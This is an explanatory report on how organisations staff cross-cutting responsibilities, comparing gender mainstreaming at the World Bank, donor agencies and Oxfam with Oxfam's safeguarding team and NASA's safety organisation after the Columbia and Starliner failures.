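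The Bank awards the tag when it approves a project, based on the appraisal document. The document must identify a gap between men and women and support this with analysis, include actions meant to close the gap, and name indicators to measure progress. A project that meets all three requirements scores 1, and any other project scores 0.

A team planning a rural road might find that women rarely reach the market because they have no safe way to travel. If it adds footpaths and a bus service and promises to count the women who use them, the project scores 1 at approval. It keeps that score even if the contractor later runs short of money and leaves out the footpaths. A project that scores 0 because its plan says less about gender also keeps its score, even if the team notices during construction that women are missing out and fixes the problem.

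The score also does not distinguish an ambitious plan from a minimal one. The evaluators built their own index of how seriously projects addressed gender and found wide differences among tagged projects. Some tried to change the causes of inequality, while others did little more than include women among the people they would serve. The Bank had loosened the criteria over time, and by 2024 nearly all projects qualified. It has since "refreshed" the tag to pick out the more ambitious projects, but the evaluators said it was too early to know whether this would work.

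Regions and departments had targets for the number of tagged projects, which gave managers a reason to make sure each project qualified. Development banks also reward staff for getting loans approved, and scoring a project's design is easy to include in that work. Results take years and are hard to measure, especially when nobody collected separate figures for women and men at the start. The Center for Global Development reports that the share of Bank projects with some gender element in their design rose from 44% in 2012 to 93% in 2023. Low-scoring projects also grew as a share of the total over that period. The Bank already used a form of scoring before 2017, so the new tag cannot account for the whole increase.

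Three other development banks had similar trouble. At the Asian Development Bank, 99% of operations had gender elements by 2023, and staff added meaningless gender indicators to get loans approved. At the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances rural projects, the time and money spent on design fell as compliance with gender requirements rose. A finer rating scale is only a partial remedy. The fund's 1-to-6 scale is supposed to separate projects that merely acknowledge gender from those that change social norms, but its evaluators said people could assign a rating by counting the men and women who took part.

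The Asian Development Bank (ADB) also assesses gender results when projects end. EBRD cites an earlier review of 72 completed ADB projects, approved between 2005 and 2015, of which 47 delivered their gender results. That is a respectable 65%, but a score given at approval could not have identified the 25 projects that didn't deliver.

Gender specialists seem to improve results more than the tag does. At the European Investment Bank, which introduced a tag in 2021, evaluators found better outcomes where specialists joined a project early and worked on it directly than where teams relied on tags and checklists. There were too few specialists to do this often. In the World Bank's mid-term review of its gender strategy, operational staff said that research on gender was hard to find and too technical unless a designated colleague helped them. Those colleagues often had too little time for the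 work and got little credit for it in their performance reviews. Gender was not a recognized career path at the Bank, and no single unit ensured there was enough expertise.

A central team can also become isolated. The Asian Development Bank (ADB) recently moved its gender experts into one division, which may improve coordination. EBRD warns that the change could erode ADB's institutional memory and weaken the experts' links with the departments that run projects, leaving everyone dependent on a small group.

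### Did the environmental reviews produce better results?

The 2010 comparison shows that the World Bank had more specialists for environment than for gender and required an environmental review of each project. It covers procedures and staff, not whether rivers were cleaner or forests safer as a result. The specialists could have spent much of their time on paperwork that had little effect on the environment.

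The environmental review could suffer from the same weakness as the gender tag, with most of the effort going into a document that helps a project win approval. The borrower was responsible for the environmental assessment and later reported on its own compliance, although it wanted the loan and would have to pay for any delay. Bank staff reviewed the work, but they belonged to an organization that valued approvals. The guidelines only suggested that staff consider the environment at completion, when they could have compared the predicted damage with the actual damage.

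The environmental review had stronger protections against this than the gender tag does. Riskier projects needed a deeper assessment, whereas the tag gives every qualifying project the same score. The protective measures could become part of the loan contract, and staff had to supervise them during the project. A specialist unit outside the project team also took part in the review. Officials could often skip gender work without breaking a rule, but they had to get around several people to skip the environmental work.

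The Bank's gender results indirectly support considering gender at the design stage. Among 138 completed projects in the 12 countries, 63% of those that had considered gender during design delivered substantial benefits, compared with 22% of those that had not. A required review might have led more teams to consider it. It would probably not have closed the whole gap, because teams were more likely to plan for gender where the government wanted it, and those governments would have helped the projects succeed anyway. A team that considers gender only because it must may also do it badly, as the spread of low-scoring projects under the tag suggests.

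The missions also differ in that an environmental reviewer mostly looks for harm, while a gender reviewer usually tries to add a benefit. An environmental reviewer can ask a borrower to move a road away from a wetland, but it is harder for a gender reviewer to say when a project has done enough. A required review is therefore likely to work better for preventing harm than for adding benefits, provided that someone checks the project after approval.

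The Philippine government required each public agency to set aside 5% of its budget for gender-related activities, and the national audit agency had begun regularly auditing how agencies spent it. Some Bank projects there that had ignored gender at approval still benefited women, because Philippine officials addressed gender while carrying out the projects.

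## Twenty-six evaluations compared: what happened to staff, tools and responsibility

Other aid organizations had much the same trouble with gender as the World Bank. In 2011 Risby and Todd compared 26 evaluations of gender work at 18 organizations, including UN agencies, the European Commission and the aid agencies of Australia, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland. The 26 include the Norwegian evaluation of 2005, the British one of 2006 and three from the World Bank.

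The 26 evaluations were chosen from about 100 that agencies had carried out between 1990 and 2010. Each looked at gender across a whole organization or theme; single projects, academic studies and managers' reviews of their own work were left out. The African Development Bank published the comparison but does not appear in it, because it had never evaluated its own gender work. Early on, the researchers listed four conditions that mainstreaming would need, then searched each evaluation for evidence on them: effective leadership, enough money and staff, suitable procedures, and incentives backed by accountability. They had also hoped to compare what the agencies achieved for women, but scaled this back because few agencies had kept proper records.

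Risby and Todd reached six conclusions. Senior managers did not support gender policies consistently. Organizations lacked accountability and incentives. They provided too little money and too few specialists. Staff used new procedures at first, then less and less. Monitoring was too patchy to show results. Newer forms of aid, such as budget support, created problems that few agencies had solved.

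Leadership came up in all 26 evaluations. In 22, evaluators found too little gender analysis (working out how a project would affect women and men differently). They stressed incentives in 20 and cited competing priorities in 16. These are counts of what evaluators wrote about, and some of the ten teams that didn't cite competing priorities may not have asked about them.

### How a policy evaporates

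Many agencies adopted their gender policies around the Beijing conference of 1995, when their leaders were paying attention and willing to spend money. Headquarters then issued manuals, checklists and action plans, and ran training courses. The manuals were often good, but staff rarely had to use them and often found them hard to apply to their own country or sector.

At the Swiss agency, evaluators found no sign that field staff used the gender toolkit, and the checklist for project proposals was voluntary. Canada's policy called for gender analysis throughout the agency's work, but evaluators found none in 23% of projects and inadequate analysis in another 67%. The Netherlands introduced a screening test that covered women's concerns, but staff came to see it as "an administrative ritual" for getting projects approved.

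Project teams often dropped gender once the work began, and collected no figures on it. A Norwegian review of 63 evaluation reports found that 38 did not mention gender. Without recorded results, supporters had no successes to point to and other staff saw little reason to bother, so interest fell further. Risby and Todd call this a vicious cycle. They also quote an evaluation that described the mood as "When you have 50 priorities, you have none." New priorities kept arriving, such as poverty targets, corruption and climate change, and most came with their own guidelines.

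UNDP (2006), the UN Development Programme's evaluation of its own gender work, follows one policy through most of these stages. In 1996 the head of UNDP reserved money for gender and expected at least 20% of the global programme budget to promote the advancement of women. UNDP set up no system to track this. In its business plan for 2000 to 2003, UNDP dropped gender as a main focus and suggested leaving such expertise to UNIFEM, the UN's fund for women. The budget of the global gender programme fell from $7.7 million for 1996–2000 to $1.5 million for 2000–2004. When the evaluators asked staff about the 1996 commitment, many were unsure what it was or whether it still existed.

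### Focal points in UNDP, UNICEF and the Swiss agency

Many agencies used focal points partly in place of full-time specialists and expected them to advise colleagues informally. Risby and Todd report that many focal points at UNDP, UNICEF, the Swiss agency and the European Commission did not know enough about gender to do this.

UNDP expected its gender focal points to be experts and advocates, to collect information and to act as contacts for headquarters. Most were junior, many were on temporary contracts, and they often had no job description for the role. One was a UN volunteer, and another did her gender work outside office hours. A third had a boss who said gender was important but warned her "not to spend too much time" on it, so she would probably have struggled to challenge that boss's projects. UNDP also had an adviser in each of six regional centres, but these advisers had no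 authority over country offices, and the one in South Africa covered 23 countries.

UNICEF's standard job descriptions did not mention gender, except for focal points at headquarters. Evaluators interviewed 94 people there who were not focal points, and two of them had gender equality as a key assignment. Everyone else could therefore easily treat gender as the focal point's job. The UNDP evaluators also thought that having a focal point could make other staff think the office had dealt with gender.

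The focal point role worked better when senior people held it. UNDP's office in India once had two focal points, both in senior posts, and colleagues took gender seriously. In Senegal the deputy head of the office took the job, so everyone knew what she expected. El Salvador's office went from one focal point, with 20% of her time set aside for gender mainstreaming, to a unit with two full-time professionals. These offices may have been more committed to begin with, since a deputy head who volunteers for the role presumably cares about it.

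### Sweden in 2002 and 2010

Sida, the Swedish aid agency, kept its focal points for years, and evaluators examined its gender work twice.

| | 2002 evaluation | 2010 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bangladesh, Nicaragua and South Africa | Included Kenya and Ethiopia |
| Focal points | Knew a great deal about gender | Had too many other duties and struggled to influence colleagues |
| Support from others | Embassy colleagues saw gender as the focal point's responsibility | No full-time gender adviser on hand, even for large country programmes |
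| Results | Practical improvements for women, with less evidence of greater equality | Mostly anecdotal, because indicators were weak or missing |

Sida's focal points in 2002 had the knowledge that many of their counterparts elsewhere lacked, but mainstreaming still did not spread beyond them. More training for focal points would not have solved this, because their colleagues lacked a reason to act and in many cases had a reason not to. Trainers in Kenya said that some district engineers found a session on gender eye-opening, but that it was unrealistic to expect them to champion the subject because their evaluations depended on the quality of their roads.

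The two evaluations covered different countries, so they cannot show whether any particular embassy improved. Despite thin staffing, Sweden counted a much larger share of its aid as support for gender equality than Norway did. But such figures record what planners intended, and the 2010 evaluation found that Sida often could not say what its projects had achieved.

### Why agencies cut their specialists

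Norad commissioned an earlier comparison of this kind from Aasen, who had led its 2005 evaluation. *Lessons from Evaluations of Women and Gender Equality in Development Cooperation* (Aasen 2006) reviewed evaluations from eight organizations and found that many had shrunk their gender units and networks when mainstreaming became the main strategy, "often as a consequence of this". The cuts were partly deliberate, because some people in the agencies believed that a strong gender unit let other advisers and managers abandon their own responsibility.

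Sida's experience in 2002 gives this belief some support, since embassy staff left gender to the person with the title. But that person was a focal point, not a strong unit, so shrinking the unit does not guarantee that colleagues will take up the work. Aasen argued that specialists and responsible managers should reinforce each other. The evaluators were cautious about recommending a particular structure, but they wanted expertise both at headquarters and in country offices. They also thought gender would lose out to other priorities in daily operations unless a strong central unit supervised the work.

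In 2011 Risby and Todd listed eight organizations that had disbanded gender departments, failed to replace specialists, or relied on a few junior or part-time staff. In a shorter version for the OECD, they added that agencies short of money often cut gender expertise before other work. They did not think hiring more specialists would be enough, because gender units often had no power over operations and their colleagues could ignore them.

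### What gender units achieved when they existed

The Norwegian foreign ministry had paid for gender units in several international organizations and later commissioned a study of three of those organizations. *WID/Gender Units and the experience of Gender Mainstreaming in Multilateral Organisations* (Geisler, Keller and Norman, 1999) examined UNDP, the World Bank and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) at headquarters and in Uganda, Malawi and Bangladesh. ("WID" stands for "women in development", the approach that came before mainstreaming.) Norway had an interest in hearing that its money had helped, but the study was often critical.

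The units were good at getting a subject onto the agenda. UNDP's unit got women's concerns into the organization's priority goals in 1990. The World Bank's women's division, which began in 1987 with heavy Norwegian funding, won over sceptical economists by arguing that investment in women was efficient. It argued successfully for girls' education and safer childbirth, which many countries' lending programmes then included. FAO had a women's unit with its own budget from 1949. FAO was one of the few organizations to make gender training compulsory in the early 1990s, and it produced a useful guide for irrigation projects.

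The units had much less influence on what happened in individual countries. At UNDP and FAO they ranked too low to direct the rest of the organization. UNDP had downgraded its unit from a division to a programme, and the unit had lost its authority over programming decisions. After that, Geisler and colleagues found, gender work in each country depended largely on the head of the office. UNDP's offices in Malawi, Bangladesh and Uganda shared the same headquarters unit, but the first two were among the leading donors on gender, while the Uganda office did very little, even though the Ugandan government was receptive.

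### Weak leadership as a rival explanation

The contrast between those offices points to the main difficulty in interpreting the 26 evaluations. A leader who cares little about gender may cut the specialists and ignore their advice. Results would then be poor after the cuts, but they might have been just as poor if the specialists had stayed. Risby and Todd describe the lack of staff as largely a symptom of weak leadership.

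None of the 26 evaluations, including the Norwegian and British ones, had a control group of similar agencies with equally committed leaders but more specialists. It is therefore unclear how much dispersal contributed to the problems. Agencies had issued similar tools for their work on women in the 1980s and early 1990s, before mainstreaming, and had run into similar problems. Dispersal cannot be the only cause, then, though it may have made an existing weakness worse.

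The number 26 also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because six organizations account for 14 of the evaluations and some people worked on several. Britha Mikkelsen, for example, took part in the Norwegian and British evaluations and was the lead author of Sida's in 2002. Risby and Todd did not formally grade the quality of the evaluations, and they searched for conditions they had chosen in advance, which made those conditions more likely to appear in their conclusions. Still, evaluators at many agencies described junior focal points and unused manuals in very similar terms, so those findings are fairly secure, though the causes are much less certain.

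### Whether accountability would have helped

Evaluators often recommended stronger accountability as the remedy. Risby and Todd warn that discussion of its effects is "almost entirely hypothetical", because they found no agency with a complete accountability system to evaluate.

The partial attempts had mixed results. FAO's 1995 plan committed each technical division to specific activities on gender, but Geisler and colleagues found the effect was modest, partly because FAO could not monitor the plan and senior managers were not committed to it. At the World Food Programme, staff used stock phrases from the gender policy throughout their performance reports, which made it impossible to tell what they could do.

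Australia's aid agency came closest to a working system. It made senior and middle managers directly responsible for gender, required annual reviews of its action plans, and increased its gender specialists from one to six. Risby and Todd considered this the best example of good practice. But their evidence came from the agency's own performance report for 2006–07, and the plan that made the reviews mandatory began only in 2008. The agency also acknowledged that, in the short term, it would have to monitor activities and procedures to claim any credit for results.

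UNDP also made large changes after its critical evaluation. UNDP says it had each unit report on gender to a committee chaired by its chief executive, began to track spending, and required managers to cover gender in their annual appraisals. It also strengthened its central gender team. A later review for UNDP found that staff skills had improved considerably, although country offices still had problems. The review credited new leadership, tracking and specialists together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

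### Success in education and health

Gender work took hold in education and health, where staff understood why it mattered and governments usually wanted it. Counting girls in classrooms is also much easier than measuring how a new road affects women. Projects in these fields more often considered gender in their design and then followed it up. Risby and Todd found that agencies had largely failed to apply the lessons in other fields, such as infrastructure.

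Some of this success may only reflect better records, since staff can report progress on a project that counts girls but not on a road project that doesn't count people. But the World Bank's women's division had also spent years making the case for girls' education. Mainstreaming seems to have worked best where specialists had already won the argument and other staff had a clear goal to meet.

Risby and Todd suggested that agencies might do better to concentrate on fields where gender work had made progress and then add one or two more. They also considered a return to projects aimed mainly at women, with more attention to the causes of inequality. In *Revisiting gender mainstreaming in international development*, Brouwers (2013) went further and called mainstreaming an illusion. She compared evaluations and reviews from many donors and found none that reported positively on the policy. She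 also criticized the evaluators, who she thought had focused so much on the strategy that they failed to ask what it did for women.

Brouwers wanted donors to stop refining the strategy of gender mainstreaming and work directly on concrete problems such as violence, poverty and women's lack of rights. Evaluators continued to study mainstreaming after she wrote. The Dutch foreign ministry's evaluation department, IOB, studied it in 2015 and returned five years later to check whether the ministry had followed its advice and to ask what was known about results.

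## Oxfam: gender work spread out, safeguarding kept in a small unit

Oxfam GB, the British member of the Oxfam confederation of charities, gave gender equality to a specialist unit in 1985, decided in 1993 that gender was every employee's job, and merged the unit into a broader team in 1996. But it kept safeguarding, which means protecting people from harm by the charity's own staff and volunteers, in a small dedicated team. The more serious public failure was in safeguarding, although the evaluations of government aid agencies might lead a reader to expect safeguarding to do better.

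### A gender unit with an end date

In 1984 the head of Oxfam's overseas work asked Suzanne Williams to act as focal point for gender. She and colleagues from other departments took time from their full-time jobs to do the work, with borrowed typewriters and no budget. She then proposed a specialist unit to David Bryer, the new overseas director. He agreed to a one-year trial, later extended to three years, because he expected gender to become part of everyone's job soon. Oxfam therefore planned to spread gender work across its staff before it had any full-time gender specialists.

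Williams, Wallace and colleagues tell this history as insiders in the essays of *The role of a specialist team*. The essays are one part of *Gender Works*, which Oxfam published in 1999. Williams calls her account a mixture of personal memory and an attempt at objectivity.

The Gender and Development Unit opened in 1985 with one full-time and one part-time post. It had to support staff and partner organizations in more than 70 countries, but it had no operational budget and no authority over anyone outside the unit. Staff who handled grant applications chose which to send to the unit. They mostly sent projects aimed at women, such as sewing and knitting, so the unit had little chance to comment on the rest of Oxfam's work.

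The gender unit's main advantage was that it reported directly to the overseas director, who invited its staff to senior meetings. It also had a committee of supporters from other departments, and six times a year it sent every field office a pack of articles, many of them by field staff. Oxfam reorganized several times in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly on the advice of business consultants, who wanted fewer people reporting to each senior manager. The unit then had to go through a line manager. Some of these managers fought for its positions and some did not, according to Tina Wallace, who worked there for five years. The unit lost much of its independent voice while it still had its own staff and name.

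### The 1996 merger

According to Crewe's *Flagships and tumbleweed*, managers renamed the unit the Gender Team in 1993, reduced its authority and made gender the responsibility of all staff. That year Oxfam also adopted its first gender policy, which the unit had produced. Three years later, Oxfam merged the Gender Team with a team that advised on the quality of its programmes. Three of the Gender Team's seven members left, Oxfam made a fourth redundant and did not renew a fifth's contract, and the other two joined the new Gender and Learning Team. Williams, by then an adviser on basic rights, returned from a posting in South Africa to find that her job title now included gender.

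Supporters of the merger could point to achievements. Most job descriptions now required a commitment to gender equity, and staff had to consider gender when appraising and evaluating projects. Attitudes had changed too. In the 1980s colleagues had asked the unit's staff what "the ladies" were plotting, and one man had wrecked a training session while its organizers looked on. Five years later, Wallace wrote, nobody said such things openly. Williams accepted that the merged team had a wider range of skills and that nobody could accuse it of being a ghetto. But she called it a "cruel myth" that mainstreaming had succeeded so well that Oxfam no longer needed the unit.

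Mainstreaming may not have been the main reason for the merger. Oxfam was cutting costs, and the unit had suffered from internal disputes. Wallace, who had left by then, thought managers closed the unit to avoid dealing with those disputes, though she acknowledged that people at Oxfam strongly contested this.

Chris Roche, who managed the merged team, was more critical of Oxfam's mainstreaming. He reported that Oxfam had accepted several country plans that used the right words about gender but didn't analyse the lives of women and men there. Some employees had told him they were afraid to question ideas about gender in case colleagues doubted their commitment. The unit had not solved the accountability problem either. According to another chapter of *Gender Works*, managers in the Middle East in the late 1980s were not penalised for ignoring gender or rewarded for addressing it.

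### Ten advisers and a missed target

The number of specialists later recovered. By November 2015 Oxfam GB had ten permanent gender advisers, four in Oxford and six in other regions, compared with seven people on the team before the merger. The advisers also worked informally with their counterparts in other Oxfams and got their positions into the confederation's plan for 2013 to 2019. Crewe attributes this to friendships and trust built up over many years, which suggests that scattered specialists can still act together if they stay long enough to know one another.

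They had much less control over money. In its 1993 policy, Oxfam promised to "prioritise" work that raised women's status. Managers revised the text for the 2003 version and someone in marketing did the final edit, after which Oxfam promised to do so "often". An internal review found that the policy let staff ignore gender in work classified as outside the priority area for gender. In 2006 Oxfam committed to spending 20% of its budget on gender, but one regional manager told staff not to get "hung up" on the figure.

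In 2014 the confederation set a target of spending 15% on programmes devoted to women's rights. The following year, Oxfam GB's advisers told senior managers that actual spending was 5%. Over five years, about 10% of the money Oxfam GB could allocate freely had gone to women's rights, ranging from 1% in one region to 17% in two others. These figures show that managers could miss a target for years, but they do not measure how well mainstreaming worked, because they leave out attention to gender in other projects. At a meeting in November 2015, one director argued against setting aside a percentage before the existing commitments were clear, and the meeting ended without a decision. A senior manager later imposed the 15% target on every department, but Crewe finished her research before anyone could tell whether spending had changed.

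Crewe observed Oxfam part-time for eighteen months and did unpaid reviews of country strategies for its gender team, so her account of these disputes is probably closer to the advisers' view than to the managers'.

Ines Smyth, a gender specialist at Oxfam, compared the charity with the Asian Development Bank and was surprised to find that the bank had built gender into its programmes more successfully. She thought this was partly because the bank had a stricter hierarchy, while Oxfam's habit of consulting everyone made it easier to forget gender. Wallace, by contrast, blamed growing hierarchy for the gender unit's decline. Both explanations are plausible. New layers of management cut the unit off from the director, but a spending target still needs someone senior enough to enforce it.

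### The safeguarding team and its warnings

Oxfam's first global head of safeguarding worked three days a week in 2012. By 2017 the safeguarding team had the equivalent of three full-time posts, according to INEQE Group's *Oxfam GB Independent Safeguarding Review* (2018). The team handled allegations from Oxfam's overseas programmes and from more than 600 shops in Britain. Country offices also had safeguarding focal points, who could spend 5% of their time on the role, or about two hours in a 40-hour week.

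Helen Evans, a former head of Oxfam's safeguarding team, told a House of Commons committee that she had worked with one administrator. She thought this was probably enough at first, but the number of reports grew faster than the team's resources. She took the problem to Oxfam's leadership team. Mark Goldring, then the chief executive, confirmed to MPs that she had brought the leadership team a report in December 2014 about violence or abuse in Oxfam's programmes. He said she was concerned that Oxfam was not doing enough "on a systematic basis". He also believed that Oxfam had told the regulator about the specific incidents it was required to report.

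INEQE's reviewers found that this reporting was late and lacked detail. In 2015 Oxfam sent the regulator a copy of its safeguarding register, which listed 122 incidents from the previous four years, including ten with no date.

Researchers at Tufts University had described Oxfam's safeguarding as best practice, though one of them, Dyan Mazurana, later explained that they had not been able to examine individual cases. Other large agencies that people had recommended to the researchers called their own work abysmal when approached. In December 2017 the regulator, the Charity Commission, praised Oxfam's strong policies and dedicated unit in *Oxfam* (2017). It also found weaknesses in how the charity spotted trends in allegations and reported them to trustees, and it questioned the balance of resources between preventing abuse and investigating it.

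Two months later, public reports of sexual misconduct by Oxfam staff in Haiti in 2010 led the Charity Commission to open a formal inquiry. In June 2019 the Commission announced its conclusion that Oxfam had failed to heed warnings, including some from its own staff, and that parts of its record amounted to mismanagement. Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* adds that the safeguarding team was too stretched to do much preventive work. The Commission had discussed this with Oxfam between 2015 and 2017, and Oxfam had promised more resources but not delivered them. The Commission found no evidence of a cover-up over Haiti, but thought Oxfam's wish to protect its reputation and its relations with donors had influenced what it disclosed.

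INEQE's reviewers examined 245 incidents from 2011 to 2018 and found what this looked like in the files:

- In 51 cases, the conduct might have been a crime in the UK. Oxfam had reported 28 of these to the police or another authority, and in 12 the victim did not want to pursue the case or involve the police. The reviewers found no sign that Oxfam had reported the other 11 or sought official advice on them.
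- Of 129 British cases, 76 met the criteria for referral to the local official who handles allegations against people working with children. The reviewers could confirm one referral.
- The team had no criteria for deciding which cases to take, and in 32 cases it had interviewed people by phone, Skype or email.
- Many entries in the register had no paperwork, and 18 case files did not appear in the register at all.

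Kate Gallafent, the lawyer the regulator appointed to oversee the review, objected that INEQE had exceeded its brief by judging Oxfam's general safeguarding arrangements from before 2017. The lead reviewer disagreed. Gallafent's objection did not cover the findings on Oxfam's investigations or its reports to the regulator.

### Which tests the team failed

The safeguarding team clearly lacked capacity. It had too few people for the number of cases, and its records were too poor for anyone to establish whether Oxfam had protected every victim.

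Oxfam also failed to hold its leaders accountable when they promised the safeguarding team more resources and did not provide them. The consequences came from the regulator, after the scandal had become public.

The result on independent voice is mixed. Evans took her concerns to the leadership team, but she was complaining about resources to the people who controlled them. The trustees could have overruled the leadership team, but they were getting weak information about safeguarding, and INEQE's reviewers found no safeguarding expertise among the trustees or senior leaders.

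A dedicated unit can therefore fail when its organization does not pay for it or act on its warnings. This is not evidence that Oxfam should have dispersed the team. Evans pointed out that many aid agencies had no safeguarding function, and the part of the work that Oxfam did spread out depended on focal points who had two hours a week for it. Senior managers made commitments on both gender and safeguarding that they did not fund, whether or not the work had its own unit.

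INEQE's reviewers recommended doing more safeguarding work locally and making it more independent of local managers. Staff in Tanzania and Rwanda respected the central team but thought people closer to the events could handle many cases, and the reviewers agreed. They proposed trained safeguarding leads in every shop and country office, with regional officers to coordinate cases. Decisions would bypass country directors and personnel managers who might know the accused.

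### What Oxfam changed

In June 2019 the regulator gave Oxfam an official warning and ordered it to draw up a plan. Oxfam tripled its safeguarding funding and hired a director of safeguarding. The director reports to the chief operating officer but can also go directly to the chief executive, the chair of the trustees and a trustee with special responsibility for safeguarding.

Oxfam committed to 100 actions and, with the regulator's approval, appointed GCPS Consulting (2020) to check them. The Charity Commission's *Charity inquiry follow-up* (2021) reports that Oxfam had fully completed 69 actions, made serious efforts on another 25 that needed more work, and only partly met four. The assessors left out the remaining two because both concerned a code of conduct that Oxfam GB could not change without the rest of the confederation. The regulator judged this enough to end its special supervision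 in February 2021.

The assessors read nearly 3,500 documents and held interviews online, mainly to check whether Oxfam had kept its promises. It is much harder to tell whether fewer people came to harm. Only 14 of the incidents in INEQE's review concerned abuse of the people Oxfam was trying to help. Low reporting is a long-standing problem in aid work, so a rise in complaints could be a good sign. Oxfam has since studied why people in Iraq, Myanmar and Ghana hesitate to report misconduct. The regulator also saw better support for victims and better handling of individual cases.

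The assessors still found three cases from June 2019 to March 2020 that Oxfam should have reported to the regulator but had not. Oxfam attributed this to human error while it was changing its procedures, and agreed to have outside auditors check its reporting every year.

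## NASA and BP: safety staff inside the operations they check

Oxfam's leaders kept a separate safeguarding team but underfunded it. At NASA, the space shuttle programme paid for most of the safety staff who reviewed its work. BP, the British oil company, left safety largely to the managers of individual refineries and oil fields until two disasters led it to build a separate safety function. NASA and BP deal with physical hazards, so their worst failures are hard to miss, whereas an aid agency can neglect women's needs for years without anyone recording it.

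### How the shuttle programme paid for its own checks

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

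NASA headquarters set safety policy and let each programme decide how to carry it out. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's field centres, such as Johnson Space Center in Houston, so its budget affected how much checking it got. The programme manager was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety and had a safety staff of one. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, managers had moved the safety staff into the directorate that prepared shuttles for launch. The board worried that inspectors there would become too familiar with the work they inspected.

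One official at Johnson held four roles, including head of the centre's shuttle safety division and the shuttle programme's own manager for safety and quality. Before each launch, he organized a safety review for headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work. NASA's inspector general had criticized the overlapping jobs in 2001.

Other reviewers had been warning NASA about its safety organization since the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986.

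| Year | What reviewers found or proposed | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, wanted a safety office with direct authority across NASA and independence from its programmes | Created the office, but its head lacked direct authority and safety work still depended on programmes and centres for money |
| 1990 | Congress's auditors found that the centres' safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw | Did not centralize the funding |
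| 1999 | An independent team found that safety staff lacked independence and that managers used past success to justify more risk | Formed another team, which recommended more open communication |
| 2002 | A task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed giving an independent safety function one of three "keys" needed for a launch | Had no such function when Columbia flew in January 2003 |

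### Silence during Columbia's last flight

Launch videos showed the foam hitting Columbia, and a team of engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. The board thought this reversed the burden of proof, because managers of a risky operation should have to show that it is safe.

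Safety staff were present among the engineers who assessed the damage, in the room that gave the flight technical support, and on the mission's management team. The board found them "largely silent" in all three places and blamed their lack of resources and expertise independent of the programme. Because they could not do detailed analysis of their own, in a meeting they could only approve the programme's engineering or argue with people who almost always knew more than they did.

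Some engineers stayed silent too. Engineers at two centres wrote worried emails that never reached the management team. Even after cuts, the damage assessment took 40 minutes to present at a lower-level meeting, and the management team then discussed it for three minutes. *Culture follows structure*, a paper from England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, similarly argues that when hospital staff stay quiet, their silence reveals something about the system they work in, not their character.

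The programme had also lost expertise in a reorganization. Boeing, a shuttle contractor, had moved the analysis of debris damage from California to Houston. In an October 2002 risk assessment, the programme predicted that the move would make flights riskier through 2003 because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California. They used a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Nobody asked the California engineers for help, and the safety staff did not step in. A central safety office with its own engineers might have noticed the problem, but any manager who remembered the October warning might have noticed it too.

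### What the board recommended

The board wanted two changes. One was an independent technical authority, which would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body that could waive them. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, explained to Warwick, a journalist at FlightGlobal, that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 hazards in which a component's failure would destroy the shuttle and its crew. The programme had waivers for 3,233 of these, about three quarters, and more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole shuttle and verify that it was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

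The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own budget and direct authority over all the shuttle's safety staff.

The safety office would check whether engineers had followed the rules, while the technical authority would write the rules and decide on exceptions, so it would have to employ engineers who understand the design. The board drew on the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. There, the technical experts were responsible for safety, and managers concerned with cost could not overrule them on requirements.

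The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a detailed plan for all this before the shuttle flew again, and annual reports to Congress afterwards. Congress assigned the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts it had created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, to check NASA's progress. According to NASA, the panel's annual report must cover the board's recommendations as well as NASA's management and safety culture.

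### What NASA built and how it changed the design

NASA first gave the technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated control of particular systems to senior engineers called technical warrant holders. It soon revised this design, and under project rules from 2007 the authority passes from headquarters through the field centre directors to engineers, safety staff and medical staff who work alongside each project. The project manager controls cost and schedule but needs these specialists' agreement to waive a requirement they are responsible for. Either side can take a disagreement up its own chain of command, as far as the head of NASA. The specialists' funding must come from outside the project.

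This arrangement put the specialists closer to daily work than they would have been in a separate body in Washington. It also made them rely on centre directors, who have reasons to accommodate a large programme because it brings work to their centre. The specialists do have some independence, but less than the board had in mind.

NASA's recent trouble with Boeing's Starliner spacecraft shows how much such a system depends on expertise. In 2024 Starliner lost the ability to manoeuvre as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts on board. NASA returned the capsule empty that September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and cultural breakdowns. The Space Review reported that Jared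 Isaacman, NASA's administrator, told staff the most troubling failure was in decision making and leadership.

According to Aerospace America, NASA had supervised Boeing's contract lightly and did not know enough about the spacecraft to certify it properly. The shuttle's safety staff had faced the same problem in meetings with programme engineers who knew more than they did. Independent funding does not solve this problem, because a specialist paid by headquarters can still know too little to object.

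The safety panel also criticized NASA for taking about 18 months to declare a mishap. Charles Precourt, a panel member, said the lack of a declaration had left it unclear for an "excessive" period who owned the risk and who could make decisions. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* explains that a declaration would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation.

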